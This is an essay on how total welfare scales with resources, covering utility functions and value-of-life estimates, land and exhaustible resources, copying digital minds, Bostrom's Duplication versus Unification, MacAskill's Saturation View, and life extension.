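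Other utility functions can also match the American figure. Economists often describe them with a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Doubling someone's consumption divides the value of another dollar by 2^γ, and the logarithm is the case where γ is 1. Every row in this table has v = 4.87 for the United States in 2006.

| γ | Neutral level | Best level |
|---|---|---|
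| 0.67 | none, welfare is positive even at zero | none, less is always better |
| 0.79 | zero | none, less is always better |
| 1 | $292 | $793 |
| 2 | about $6,470 | about $12,950 |

The evidence doesn't settle which row is right. Adhami and colleagues report that some studies find the value of life rising faster than income, which fits a high γ, while others find it rising more slowly. With γ at 2, the average life in 84 of the 101 countries would have been worth less than nothing in 1960. With the logarithm and half the baseline value of life, the same would be true of 67 countries. To avoid these implausible results, the paper uses curves that reach zero exactly at Zimbabwe's 1995 consumption, so the neutral level in those checks is an assumption. Trammell and Jones found a gap between a fixed logarithm and value-of-life data, which is a further reason for caution.

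A different estimate starts from the poorest life a person could survive. Suppose survival takes $120 a year, and imagine offering someone at that level a gamble that will either kill them or raise their income to $38,000 a year. With logarithmic welfare, the rise is worth 5.76 units. If x is the value of life at $120 and p is the highest risk of death the person would accept, then

x = (1 − p) × (x + 5.76)

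so x = 5.76 × (1 − p)/p. The neutral level follows from x, and the best level is 2.72 times the neutral level unless that is too little to survive on.

| Highest acceptable risk of death | Value of life at $120 | Neutral level | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.76 | $0.38 | $120 |
| 83% | 1.15 | $38 | $120 |
| 95% | 0.30 | $89 | $241 |
| 100% | 0 | $120 | $326 |

Under logarithmic utility and the total view, anyone who would refuse an 85 per cent risk of death to escape bare subsistence must accept that the best standard of living is bare subsistence. The function used by Adhami and colleagues instead gives life at that level, $120 a year, a value of −0.89, which implies that the person would be better off dead.

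The difference affects how much population size matters compared with prosperity. Suppose everyone in a population lives on $1,200 a year. For someone who would accept a 50 per cent risk in the gamble, increasing the population by 46 per cent would add as much total welfare as raising everyone's income to $50,000. For someone who would accept 83 per cent, it would take an increase of 108 per cent, and with the neutral level of $292, it would take 264 per cent. In all three cases, quadrupling the population would add more total welfare than the rise in income.

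### Land and other fixed inputs

None of these calculations shows that the resources for more people exist. A growing society can't usually expand everything that people need at once.

Suppose total output is K^0.3 × L^0.1 × N^0.6, where K is machines and buildings, L is land and N is the number of workers, who are also the whole population. With logarithmic welfare, the population that maximises total welfare is proportional to K^0.75 × L^0.25, and so is the maximum itself. Doubling machines, buildings and land together therefore doubles maximum total welfare, but doubling machines and buildings on the same land raises it by only 68 per cent. Ten doublings of machines and buildings alone raise it to 181 times its original level, whereas a linear relation would give 1,024 times.

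How fixed an input is depends on technology and behaviour. Ord distinguishes a soft limit, beyond which people can't carry on as usual without disaster, from a hard limit, which no available technology or policy could overcome. Food production is close to a soft limit because people already use most arable land, but far from a hard one because raising animals for meat uses land inefficiently. New technology can also raise limits. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, but new cereal varieties, irrigation, fertilisers and pesticides greatly increased harvests.

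Ord also warns that what is technically possible may not be socially achievable. If people in rich countries refuse to eat less meat, they may drive up food prices beyond what the poor can pay. Whether one calls this overpopulation or overconsumption, the Earth can then support fewer people than its physical limits would allow.

### A stock shared between generations

If every life uses the same amount of an exhaustible resource, a fixed stock supports the same number of lives however those lives are spread over time. A stock sufficient for 100 billion lives could support ten generations of 10 billion or twenty generations of 5 billion. Total welfare is still linear in the stock, but a larger population today means fewer people later.

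In most models, a planner who gives more weight to the number of people chooses a larger population. But Lawson and Spears, in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, show that such a planner may want fewer people today if a resource is exhaustible and the discount rate, the rate at which the planner reduces the weight of later welfare, is low enough. They also apply their model to climate change and find that, with plausible figures, this effect matters for both the direction and the size of the best population policy.

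For example, if later technology halved the amount of the resource each life requires, postponing one billion lives would leave enough for two billion. A planner who cares equally about all generations would wait, while one who discounts the future heavily would not.

Annual measures of welfare, such as the one Adhami and colleagues use, can leave out this loss. A country that used up a mineral deposit to support a temporary rise in population would have high welfare growth until the deposit ran out.

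That doesn't make a smaller population an effective environmental policy. Kuruc (2026) argues in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* that depopulation helps the environment far less than is widely believed. On the total view, a smaller population also means a large direct loss of welfare. Ord compares a world population one billion smaller with the loss of everyone who has ever lived in the United Kingdom and Ireland, a total of fewer than a billion people.

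### Ideas that everyone can use

Larger populations can also make resources more productive. In Ord's example, a hammer benefits one user at a time, so its value hardly depends on how many people there are, but a song, once written and recorded, costs very little to copy, so its value grows with the number of listeners. The same is true of software, medical discoveries and better systems of government. More people also means more inventors and artists, and larger audiences make it worthwhile to produce things for minority tastes.

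Ideas can offset the effect of scarce land. In the example above, suppose productivity is also proportional to N^β. If β is 0.1, doubling the population makes everyone's inputs about 7 per cent more productive. Doubling machines and buildings on the same land then exactly doubles the best total. In this model, the total is linear in machines and buildings when β equals land's exponent in the production formula. If β were 0.2, doubling machines and buildings would multiply the total by 2.83.

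Ord doubts that twice as many people would produce twice as much value from ideas. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, and people have limited time for films and books. He suggests that a larger population could take some of the benefit as leisure instead. If the population doubled, creative and scientific workers could halve their hours and society would still get the same flow of new work.

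Evidence suggests that discoveries become harder to make. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises a study of several industries in which research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the growth theory Jones favours, a larger population still helps when discoveries get harder, but living standards keep rising only if research effort keeps growing. He also finds that, in standard models with a declining population, living standards stagnate as the population vanishes.

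Evidence from countries with falling birth rates is less supportive. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) find that countries and regions with lower birth rates have more patents for labour-saving technology. They also find faster growth in productivity and GDP per working-age adult, and no negative effect on total GDP. They attribute this to a scarcity of young workers, which encourages firms to replace labour.

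This seriously challenges the assumption that a country with more births will innovate faster. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the world's population size, because a country with few children could benefit from inventions that a larger world made possible. Comparing countries with different birth rates doesn't show what would happen if the number of inventors fell everywhere.

Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, finds that continued low fertility would probably lower US living standards slightly, and only after a long adjustment. A return to replacement fertility would lower them for several decades. These estimates are per person, and on the total view the smaller population matters much more. With v near 5, a population 10 per cent smaller reduces total welfare by as much as cutting everyone's consumption by about 39 per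 cent.

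## Copying digital minds, and whether duplicates add welfare

The number of digital minds could grow more nearly in proportion to resources than the number of humans can. Raising a person takes years of care, and fixed inputs such as land limit how many people a society can support. Copying a program takes only more hardware and the power to run it. But copies can be identical, and philosophers disagree about whether a thousand identical lives contain a thousand times as much welfare as one.

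### Why copying fits the linear model

Software can be copied exactly, so a copied mind starts with everything the original has learned. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a fully developed copy of the newest edition can immediately replace a deleted digital mind, whereas humans take nine months to produce a baby. Copying also avoids the cost of feeding, housing and teaching a child for about two decades.

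A copy of a digital mind doesn't need to grow up before it can work. Suppose each digital worker earns enough every month to buy the hardware for one more copy. The population would double monthly, so one mind would become more than a billion in thirty months. A human population growing by 2 per cent a year would need about 1,050 years for the same thirty doublings.

Every copy of a digital mind needs the same hardware and power. If running one copy for a year takes h units of resources and gives it a welfare of u, then R units support R/h copies with a total welfare of u × R/h, so doubling the resources doubles total welfare. Welfare is also easier to compare between copies than between different individuals, because two runs of the same program have the same neutral level and respond to resources in the same way, even if nobody knows what that level is.

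Developing the original mind is a fixed cost, so it hardly matters once there are very many copies. Shulman and Bostrom expect natural resources to become the limiting factor in the long run, as hardware multiplies. Doubling the number of chips is of little use if the supply of electricity stays the same. Total welfare is linear in resources only if everything a computer needs grows together.

Total welfare can grow linearly with resources and still be low or negative. Companies that copy minds for profit will keep adding copies as long as each earns more than it costs to run, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that this could push wages down towards what a machine needs to subsist. If welfare is logarithmic and the neutral level is 1 unit of resources per mind, welfare per unit of resources peaks at 0.37, when each mind gets 2.72 units. If minds live on 1.2 units each, it is only 0.15. If they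 can survive and work on 0.8, which is below the neutral level, it is −0.28, and doubling the resources makes total welfare twice as negative.

Companies might also erase minds often, to make room for newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. Hardware that runs a hundred minds at a time for a century provides 10,000 years of life, whether it runs the same hundred throughout or a new hundred every year. The two are equally good if only years of life count, but Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility that death is bad in itself, apart from the life it prevents. If each year is worth 1 and each death subtracts 0.5, the total is 9,950 when the same hundred minds run all century and are then erased, and 5,000 when the minds are replaced every year.

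### How much life a unit of resources buys

Digital minds may also need fewer resources than humans. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a humanlike mind to become much cheaper than keeping a human brain and body alive. Virtual goods tend to cost less than physical housing and transport, and a digital mind need not suffer from disease, pollution or ageing.

In their illustration, the energy that sustains one human for one month could instead sustain ten digital minds for one year. That is 120 mind-months, so the same energy supports 120 times as much life. If a month of life is as good for a digital mind as for a human, it also produces 120 times as much welfare.

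The factor of 120 is hypothetical, and how ambitious it is depends on how we count human energy use. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so a digital mind would have to run on less than one watt to be 120 times as efficient. The average American's share of US energy use is closer to 10,000 watts, and by that measure a digital mind could use about 80 watts.

Low resource needs raise total welfare much more when the population size can change. Suppose the neutral level is 1 for humans and 1/120 for digital minds, and welfare is logarithmic for both. With an endowment of 100, the highest possible total welfare is 37 for humans and about 4,400 for digital minds. If the population had to stay at 37, replacing humans with digital minds would raise the total only to 214, because extra resources add little welfare for minds that already have far more than their neutral level.

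In work on existential risk, Bostrom estimates that over the very long run the accessible universe could support at least 10^32 human lives of a hundred years each, or at least 10^52 if computers simulate the minds. Even if a simulated life contained a billionth as much welfare as a biological one, the simulated lives would contain a hundred billion times as much welfare in total. Both figures depend on guesses about how far civilisation could spread, and the larger one also depends on how much computation a human mind requires.

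Forecasts for the next few decades are far smaller. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects demand to limit the number more than computing power does. If people want only so many virtual friends and assistants, more hardware won't produce proportionally more minds.

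Political choices could matter just as much. In one scenario in Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), people create a million digital minds within five years of the first one. People might then decide to stop, and the number might not reach a billion for hundreds of years. But the number could pass a billion within a couple more years if the minds had a drive to procreate.

It is also unclear what counts as one mind. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of processors might converse as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller counts a hundred minds in this case because users meet a hundred, but someone who counts running systems might count one. The formula u × R/h gives a definite total only once we specify what kind of individual h refers to.

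All of this assumes that digital minds can have welfare. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and they mention that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness. Shiller defines digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, so forecasts that use this definition may count minds without welfare. If a kind of mind has a 10 per cent chance of having welfare, the expected total is a tenth as large as it would be if welfare were certain, but it is still proportional to the number of copies. Making more exact copies doesn't reduce the risk that none of them has welfare, because if one has no welfare, the others presumably don't either.

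### Two experiences or one

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in exactly the same physical state. On a view Bostrom calls Duplication, the brains produce two experiences that feel exactly alike. On the rival view, Unification, both brains produce a single experience. How many experiences there are is a separate question from how many persons there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one.

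Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by showing what follows from rejecting it. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so a concern for pain gives no reason not to do it. Torturing someone would likewise add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere.

Such copies may well exist. Bostrom cites cosmological data suggesting that the universe is probably infinite, in which case random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause a new pain or pleasure.

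Another argument against Unification is that it would undermine evidence from measurement. Physicists measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 by mistake. On Duplication, correct readings vastly outnumber mistaken ones, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the temperature is 2.7. On Unification, each distinct experience occurs once, however many brains have it, and there are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7. A reading would then be almost no evidence of the temperature.

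Unification also makes experience depend on distant events. In Bostrom's example, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that some other brain has already been in.

The moral arguments show that Unification would be unwelcome, not that it is false. In a mailing-list discussion, Bruno (2008) called the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking" and suggested that what matters is how common different histories are relative to one another. The argument from evidence is harder to dismiss, because supporters of Unification must explain how observations could provide evidence in an infinite universe. They could reply that an experience is stronger evidence when more brains produce it. But if the number of brains matters for evidence, it is hard to see why it shouldn't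 matter for pain. If it does, Unification gives the same totals as Duplication.

Bostrom found only one explicit published view, Zuboff's, which favours Unification. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching parts, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you end up on the other side without crossing the table at any particular moment, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

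The answer may differ if welfare consists in getting what one wants. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, argue that copies with the same goals and commitments are separate bearers of interests but have the same interests, so the interests at stake don't grow in proportion to the number of copies. They also argue that deleting one copy need not frustrate any interest if another continues its projects. They accept that each copy may count separately if welfare depends on experience.

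Yoshizawa and Kanai's account is more plausible for some goals than for others. If a thousand copies all want a disease cured, a single cure satisfies them all. But if each copy wants to go on existing itself, the survival of one doesn't satisfy the rest. They allow for this by noting that an agent may be committed to continuing its own particular realisation.

### Splitting a computer

Bostrom also asks when a second experience begins. In his example, a computer made of copper wires runs a conscious program. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the halves apart and adjusts the power supply so that each runs as the original did. According to Duplication, one mind has become two.

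Bostrom thinks the change happens when the insulation is added. Without it, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow through the lower half, so the two halves form one system. Once insulated, each half would carry out its own computation if it received different inputs.

The engineer could also insulate one component at a time, letting the two channels rejoin after each. At first this creates no second mind, because a single logic gate is too simple to have experiences. As the separate stretches grow longer, parts of a second stream of experience appear, until the whole stream occurs twice.

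Suppose each logic gate in a computer has a 99 per cent chance of giving the right output, and on one lucky run every gate does. Suppose the same run also occurs on a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, ending with one whose gates produce outputs purely at random. The first computer runs the program, but the last only matches it by chance.

Bostrom finds it implausible that all experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as reliability declines, so a computer could produce 0.85 of a mind. There would be less experience in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches, but it would not feel any fainter. Someone could instead hold that at intermediate levels of reliability there is no fact about whether the computer runs the program.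 Bostrom thinks fractional numbers would still be a useful refinement of the idea of a mind.

In these cases, welfare depends less directly on the quantity of materials. Slicing a computer in two doubles the number of minds without adding copper, so an engineer could get more minds from the same metal by using thinner wires. For any given design, doubling the number of independent computers still doubles the number of minds. But two machines that look equally capable from outside could produce very different amounts of welfare, depending on how many independent processes each contains.

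### When copies diverge

Suppose a thousand copies of a mind run for one year, and that year is worth 1 unit of welfare to each. The table shows their total welfare if their inputs differ from some point on.

| When the copies diverge | Total on Duplication | Total on Unification |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one day | 1,000 | 997 |
| After six months | 1,000 | 500.5 |
| Never | 1,000 | 1 |

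In every row, total welfare on Duplication is proportional to the number of copies. On Unification, the total stays at 1 if the copies never diverge, however much hardware runs them. But if they diverge after a day, two thousand copies have almost exactly twice as much welfare as a thousand.

Copies of a digital mind stay identical only under quite strict conditions. Bostrom's example is a deterministic program that contains both a mind and its virtual world, started from the same conditions on two reliable computers. Digital workers with different tasks would diverge almost immediately.

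Small changes to each life could also avoid the loss on Unification. In a later post on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill points out that a slightly different shade on a background object would make an experience new and give it its full value. With 173 such details, each in two noticeable versions, 10^52 lives could all be different.

### The monoculture problem

A universe of lives that differ only in their background colours may seem nearly as disappointing as a universe of exact copies. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this worry in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (draft, April 2026), which is based on work with Christian Tarsney. Under the total view, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find the life that produces the most welfare per unit and repeat it as often as possible. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

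The problem isn't peculiar to the total view. MacAskill compares two worlds with equally many people. In Variety, everyone leads a very good life and hardly any two lives are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is better:

- Pareto: if the same individuals exist in two worlds, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better.
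- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose three different lives have welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8. Raising the lower two to 10 while keeping the lives different makes the world better, by Pareto. The improved world is exactly as good, by Anonymity, as one with three copies of the first life at 10, because both contain three individuals at that level. So the three copies are better than the original three lives. Any ranking that uses only welfare levels ignores what the lives are otherwise like, so it must either give this result or leave Variety and Homogeneity incomparable.

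MacAskill accepts that variety helps people learn and is a sensible hedge when nobody knows which lives are best, but he thinks these reasons don't fully explain its appeal. He imagines a moment more wonderful than anything anyone has yet experienced. It never happens, because another moment is very slightly better for the same resources and the universe repeats that one almost endlessly instead. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss. The essay also compares lives to works of art, since Michelangelo's *David* seems to have a value that its thousandth replica lacks, and points out that most people want variety within their own lives.

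### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, similar experiences add less value as their number grows. MacAskill imagines a map of all possible types of experience, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds "intensity" at its own place on the map and nearby, in proportion to its welfare. A concave function with a ceiling then converts the intensity at each place into value. The value of a world is the sum of these values across the map, minus a similar sum for bad experiences.

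The essay's simplified example uses a square map of nine cells. The eight outer cells are types of experience with substantial welfare, and the middle cell is for experiences with almost none. An experience in an outer cell spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all cells that touch it, including diagonally. If a cell's intensity is x, its value is

φ(x) = x/(x + 1)

An intensity of 1 gives a value of 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and the value stays below 1 however high the intensity. A type in the middle of a side reaches six cells, counting its own, so a world with only that type has a value below 6. A varied world can reach all nine cells and approach a value of 9.

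In the table below, the uniform world contains only one such type, and the varied world divides the same total welfare equally among the eight outer types.

| Total welfare | Value of the uniform world | Value of the varied world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

At the lowest level, value is close to total welfare, so variety hardly matters. Suppose the varied lives produce only 80 per cent as much welfare from the same resources. If the uniform world has a welfare of 0.6, it is still better, with a value of 0.55 against 0.45 for the varied world. If the uniform world has a welfare of 60, the varied world is better despite its lower total welfare, with a value of 7.45 against 5.45.

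The ceiling also lets the view avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In the nine-cell example, barely good experiences affect only the middle cell, so their total value stays below 1 however many there are. A world of varied, excellent experiences is therefore better.

### Linear at first, bounded in the end

MacAskill's full version has an enormous number of types instead of nine, and each experience affects only a tiny part of the map. It also assumes that value stays roughly linear until similar experiences become very numerous. Under the Saturation View, unlike Unification, a second exact copy of a blissful life therefore adds almost as much value as the first, and a copy that differs only in background colour adds about the same amount as an exact copy.

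MacAskill suggests, as an example, that it might take 10^36 replicas to get halfway to the ceiling for one type. With that figure and a curve shaped like x/(x + 1), if all of Bostrom's 10^32 biological lives were of one type, their value would be only 0.01 per cent below the linear total. But 10^52 copies of one simulated life would be worth no more than 10^36 lives at full value. If the 10^52 lives belonged to 10^20 sufficiently different types, with 10^32 of each, almost no value would be lost.

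The total could therefore stay nearly linear for a very long time, if whoever controls the resources keeps finding new kinds of good life. It can't do so forever, because the whole map also has a ceiling. With some saturation functions, each region would add value almost in proportion to resources until it was nearly full, and hardly any after that. The essay gives one such function that is still within about one part in 10,000 of linear when it is halfway to its ceiling.

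*Eigenism* (2026), another recent proposal, has a ceiling for a different reason. It divides the credit for any shared contribution equally among everyone who makes it. If M similar newcomers join N existing people, the newcomers' contribution depends on the fraction M/(N + M). With ten existing people, that fraction is 0.5 for ten newcomers and 0.99 for 990, and it never reaches 1.

### Costs and objections

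MacAskill regards suffering as the most serious difficulty. If bad experiences saturate in the same way as good ones, additional suffering hardly matters once enough of the same kind exists. Suppose one cell already has a suffering intensity of 999. Adding another 1,000 makes the world worse by only 0.0005, and a new pleasure with an intensity of 0.001 in an empty cell would outweigh that.

MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. The alternative is to cap the value of happiness but not the disvalue of suffering. But then enough barely bad lives could outweigh any amount of bliss, and tiny risks of vast suffering could dominate every decision. The essay leaves the choice open.

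The value of a new life also depends on the background population, meaning everyone a choice doesn't affect. If enough similar lives exist in a distant galaxy, an excellent life here adds very little. A reader of Forethought's newsletter who has an identical twin asked whether this gives the two of them less moral worth. In practice it would make almost no difference, because two similar lives are far too few to saturate a type. A commenter on *The Saturation View* in an online forum still finds the principle hard to accept, because torture is no less bad for its victim when others have suffered in the same way.

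The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on the newsletter, thinks Homogeneity is obviously better, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody benefits from the variety. *The Reified Referent*, a critical essay, describes two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In the first world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second, both have the meal. Everyone's welfare is the same in both worlds, yet on the Saturation View the first is better.

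MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about whether anyone in Variety is better off. Similarly, someone who chooses a varied life over endlessly repeating its best moment makes some moments worse for the sake of the whole. This analogy has limited force, because that person lives the whole varied life, while nobody lives through the whole of a varied world. MacAskill answers that the boundaries between people may not matter morally, so we could treat all lives as parts of one life. Many people who reject the total view do so because they think those boundaries matter.

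Some critics think the intuition is a mistake. A forum commenter argues that people count the harm of uniformity twice, because they imagine being bored or lonely in Homogeneity even though the example stipulates that everyone's welfare is as high as possible. A newsletter reader adds that exact copies of one person couldn't have real friendships with the different people that person remembers. If friendship is part of welfare, identical lives might not be the best ones. This would reduce the monoculture problem, though it wouldn't rule out copying whole communities.

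A commenter on *The Reified Referent* defends something like the Saturation View without relying on a taste for variety. Identical copies cannot tell from their experience which copy they are, so in a sense nobody seems to benefit when another copy appears. But it would be odd if changing one pixel in each of a hundred identical experiences raised their total worth from that of one experience to that of a hundred. It seems more natural that the amount of experience rises gradually as copies become more different. Bostrom's arguments for Duplication challenge the first step of this reasoning, since a hundred identical torments seem much worse than one.

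An infinite universe creates a similar problem for Unification and the Saturation View. If every type of experience already occurs infinitely often, the map is full and nothing anyone does can change its value. MacAskill acknowledges that we may live in such a world. The essay's preferred remedy uses hyperreal numbers, which include positive quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number, so that one more good life still makes the world better by an infinitesimal amount. Each world keeps its ordinary real-valued score, and the infinitesimals only break ties. If the map is already full, though, all the options have the same score, so the infinitesimals decide every choice.

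### How different is different enough

How quickly returns diminish depends on how finely the map divides experiences. If every small difference in career or taste creates a new type, returns will hardly diminish as digital minds that start as copies go on to live different lives. If types are very broad, a few kinds of good life could fill most of the map, and additional resources would soon bring little gain.

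MacAskill's essay by default treats the map as a mathematical structure chosen to give plausible rankings, not one derived from an independent measure of similarity, and leaves open whether anything deeper supports it. The same applies to the assumption that barely good experiences can affect only a limited part of the map. The essay's answer to the Repugnant Conclusion depends on this assumption. MacAskill argues that some experiences, such as creative insight and awe, don't come in barely good forms. A forum commenter considers the assumption ad hoc, since barely good lives might be just as diverse as excellent ones.

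Lives that mix great joy with great suffering are a difficulty for this view, because they can contain every type of excellent experience and still be barely worth living overall. MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences instead of whole lives, and accepts that a huge population of these lives could then be better than a smaller population of wonderful ones.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to drawing such a map at all. It argues that people discover which lives are worth living by trying different ones, and that a theorist can't know in advance what they will find. On this view, variety matters because it leads to discoveries, which a map fitted to one group's present intuitions can't replace. That is a good reason not to fill the universe with copies of whichever mind looks best today, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question about what would be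 best once the search is over. Someone with a lot of hardware would then have to choose between another copy of the best life found and a slightly less good life that nobody has lived.

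## Longer and faster lives

Resources can also give an existing person more time. The arithmetic is the same as for numbers of people. Suppose someone spends a budget R evenly over a life of T years, and that years of life add up. Lifetime welfare is then

T × u(R/T)

This is the formula for N people sharing an endowment, with years in place of people. If the person can choose T freely, the best plan is to spend c* every year and live for R/c* years. Lifetime welfare is then k × R, which is linear in the budget. But if T is limited, money beyond a certain point can only increase spending per year, and lifetime welfare is concave again.

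The table below is an illustration, not an estimate from any study. It applies Adhami and colleagues' yearly welfare function to one person with $3.04 million, enough for eighty years of consumption at the 2006 American average.

| Length of life | Spending per year | Welfare per year | Lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | $38,000 | 4.87 | 390 |
| 200 years | $15,200 | 3.95 | 791 |
| 1,000 years | $3,040 | 2.34 | 2,344 |
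| 3,835 years | $793 | 1.00 | 3,835 |
| 8,000 years | $380 | 0.26 | 2,119 |

Total welfare is highest if the person lives some 3,800 years on about $793 a year, the best level of annual spending under this function. Doubling the budget would double both lifespan and total welfare. If the person still died at eighty, doubling the budget would raise lifetime welfare only from 390 to 445.

The same $3.04 million could instead support 48 people for eighty years each at $793 a year, producing the same total welfare. If only the sum of welfare matters, it makes no difference whether one person or 48 people live those years.

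The size of the gain depends heavily on the welfare function. If γ is 2 instead of 1 (the logarithmic case), the best level of spending is about $12,950 a year. The budget then lasts 235 years, and lifetime welfare is 1.8 times that of the eighty-year life, compared with nearly ten times in the logarithmic case.

In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), held on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 March 2025, Andreas Mogensen of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford assumed that the value of an outcome is strictly concave in resources if the population is fixed. MacAskill agreed for current technology, but replied that indefinite life extension might change this, at least if well-being is proportional to the number of happy years lived. Mogensen also asked why concavity should matter, since the curve may flatten out at a level far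 above anything people have today.

MacAskill's reply requires that each extra year of life take roughly the same amount of resources, and that welfare add up across those years.

### What an extra year costs today

People cannot yet buy extra years of life at a constant price. Hall and Jones (2007) ask how a society should divide its income between health care and other consumption in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*. In the United States, health care rose from 5.2 per cent of total spending in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000, while life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years.

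In their basic model, lifetime welfare is life expectancy multiplied by yearly welfare, and spending on health raises life expectancy. The best ratio of health spending to other consumption is

h/c = v × η

where v is the value-of-life factor and η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1 per cent. As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable relative to another year's consumption, so v rises. If η were 0.05, people should spend 9 per cent of their income on health when v is 2, 20 per cent when v is 4.87 and 33 per cent when v is 10.

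Hall and Jones contrast an extra year of life with a third car or another television, which adds little for someone who already has plenty. In most projections from their full model, the best share of income to spend on health exceeds 30 per cent by the middle of this century.

Another explanation for the rise in health spending is that researchers keep inventing expensive treatments. Hall and Jones accept that this plays a role, but they point out that nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists, and that countries with very different health systems have all increased the share they spend on health. Their model describes what a society ought to spend, though, so a rising share doesn't show that Americans spend the money well.

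The rising health share doesn't show that living twice as long is worth twice as much, either. Hall and Jones note that the share would still rise with income if lifetime welfare were x^α × u(c), where x is life expectancy and α is close to zero. Someone with that welfare function would gain very little from living twice as long. The share rises because the value of consumption levels off, whether or not the value of years does too.

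Medicine also adds too little life at present for lifetime welfare to be close to linear in resources. If η is 0.05, someone who doubled both health spending and other consumption would add less than three years to a life of eighty and raise their lifetime welfare by about 18 per cent, mostly because of the extra consumption. Hall and Jones add that if no treatment could extend life beyond 100, health spending would stop rising at that point.

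### Longer lives and the risks worth taking

A technology that greatly lengthened life might justify much larger risks than one that only made people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that would raise growth in consumption per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but might kill everyone as soon as people started to use it. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that a planner who maximises total welfare and discounts the future should accept. In some cases the AI also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In others it immediately makes consumption infinite.

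| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, yearly welfare has a maximum. Jones sets v at 6 for the United States today, so if γ is 2, the average American already has six sevenths of that maximum. Even infinite consumption would add only the remaining seventh, which isn't worth much risk of extinction.

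Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and a death rate of 1 per cent raises the total discount rate to 2 per cent. Halving the death rate lowers it to 1.5 per cent, which makes a constant stream of yearly welfare worth a third more. A 25 per cent risk of losing the whole stream would cancel that gain. Longevity therefore accounts for about 25 of the 29 percentage points in the table, and faster growth for the rest.

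Jones also gives a simpler example without discounting. If N people are born each year and each lives for LE years, welfare is

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

where δ is the risk of extinction. Doubling LE then justifies any risk up to 50 per cent.

This example depends on the number of births staying the same when people live longer, which, as Jones notes, doubles the population. But if resources could support only a fixed number of people at a time, doubling lifespans would halve the number of births. Apart from the resources saved by raising and educating fewer children, total welfare would then stay the same, so the total view would justify no extra risk for the sake of longevity. People already alive would still gain from longer lives, so longevity matters more on person-affecting views.

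Jones acknowledges other limits. The model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and many people think extinction is worse. It may also be best to delay using the AI while researchers make it safer.

### Running a mind faster

A digital mind running a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. They argue that the well-being someone gains from extra life should be measured by experienced time rather than calendar time.

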